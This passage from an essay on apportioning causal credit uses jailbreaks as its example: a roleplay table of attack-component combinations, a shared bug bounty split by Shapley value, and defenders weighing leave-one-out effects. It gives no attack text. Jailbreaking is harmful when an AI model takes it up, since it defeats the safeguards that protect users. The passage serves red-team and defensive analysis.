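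Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The eight-cell roleplay table is the equivalent for a jailbreak. Anyone who has the table can calculate the shares, but the shares alone are not enough to reconstruct it.

Some decisions require a division anyway. Courts may have to split damages between parties who caused a loss together, and Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines whether comparing causes is a workable way to do it. A company might offer one reward for a jailbreak that three researchers built from separate parts. The Shapley value would be a reasonable way to divide the reward, because it pays out the full amount and treats equal contributions equally. The researchers could agree to this method in advance without believing that it measures a fact about causation.

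Other decisions don't require dividing credit. Baron, Beebee and colleagues argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?* that causation need not come in degrees, because people can use whichever feature of the world matters for their purpose. For example, a defender who can block one component of a known attack needs the leave-one-out effects, and a developer who can train on only four kinds of attack needs the value of each set of four.
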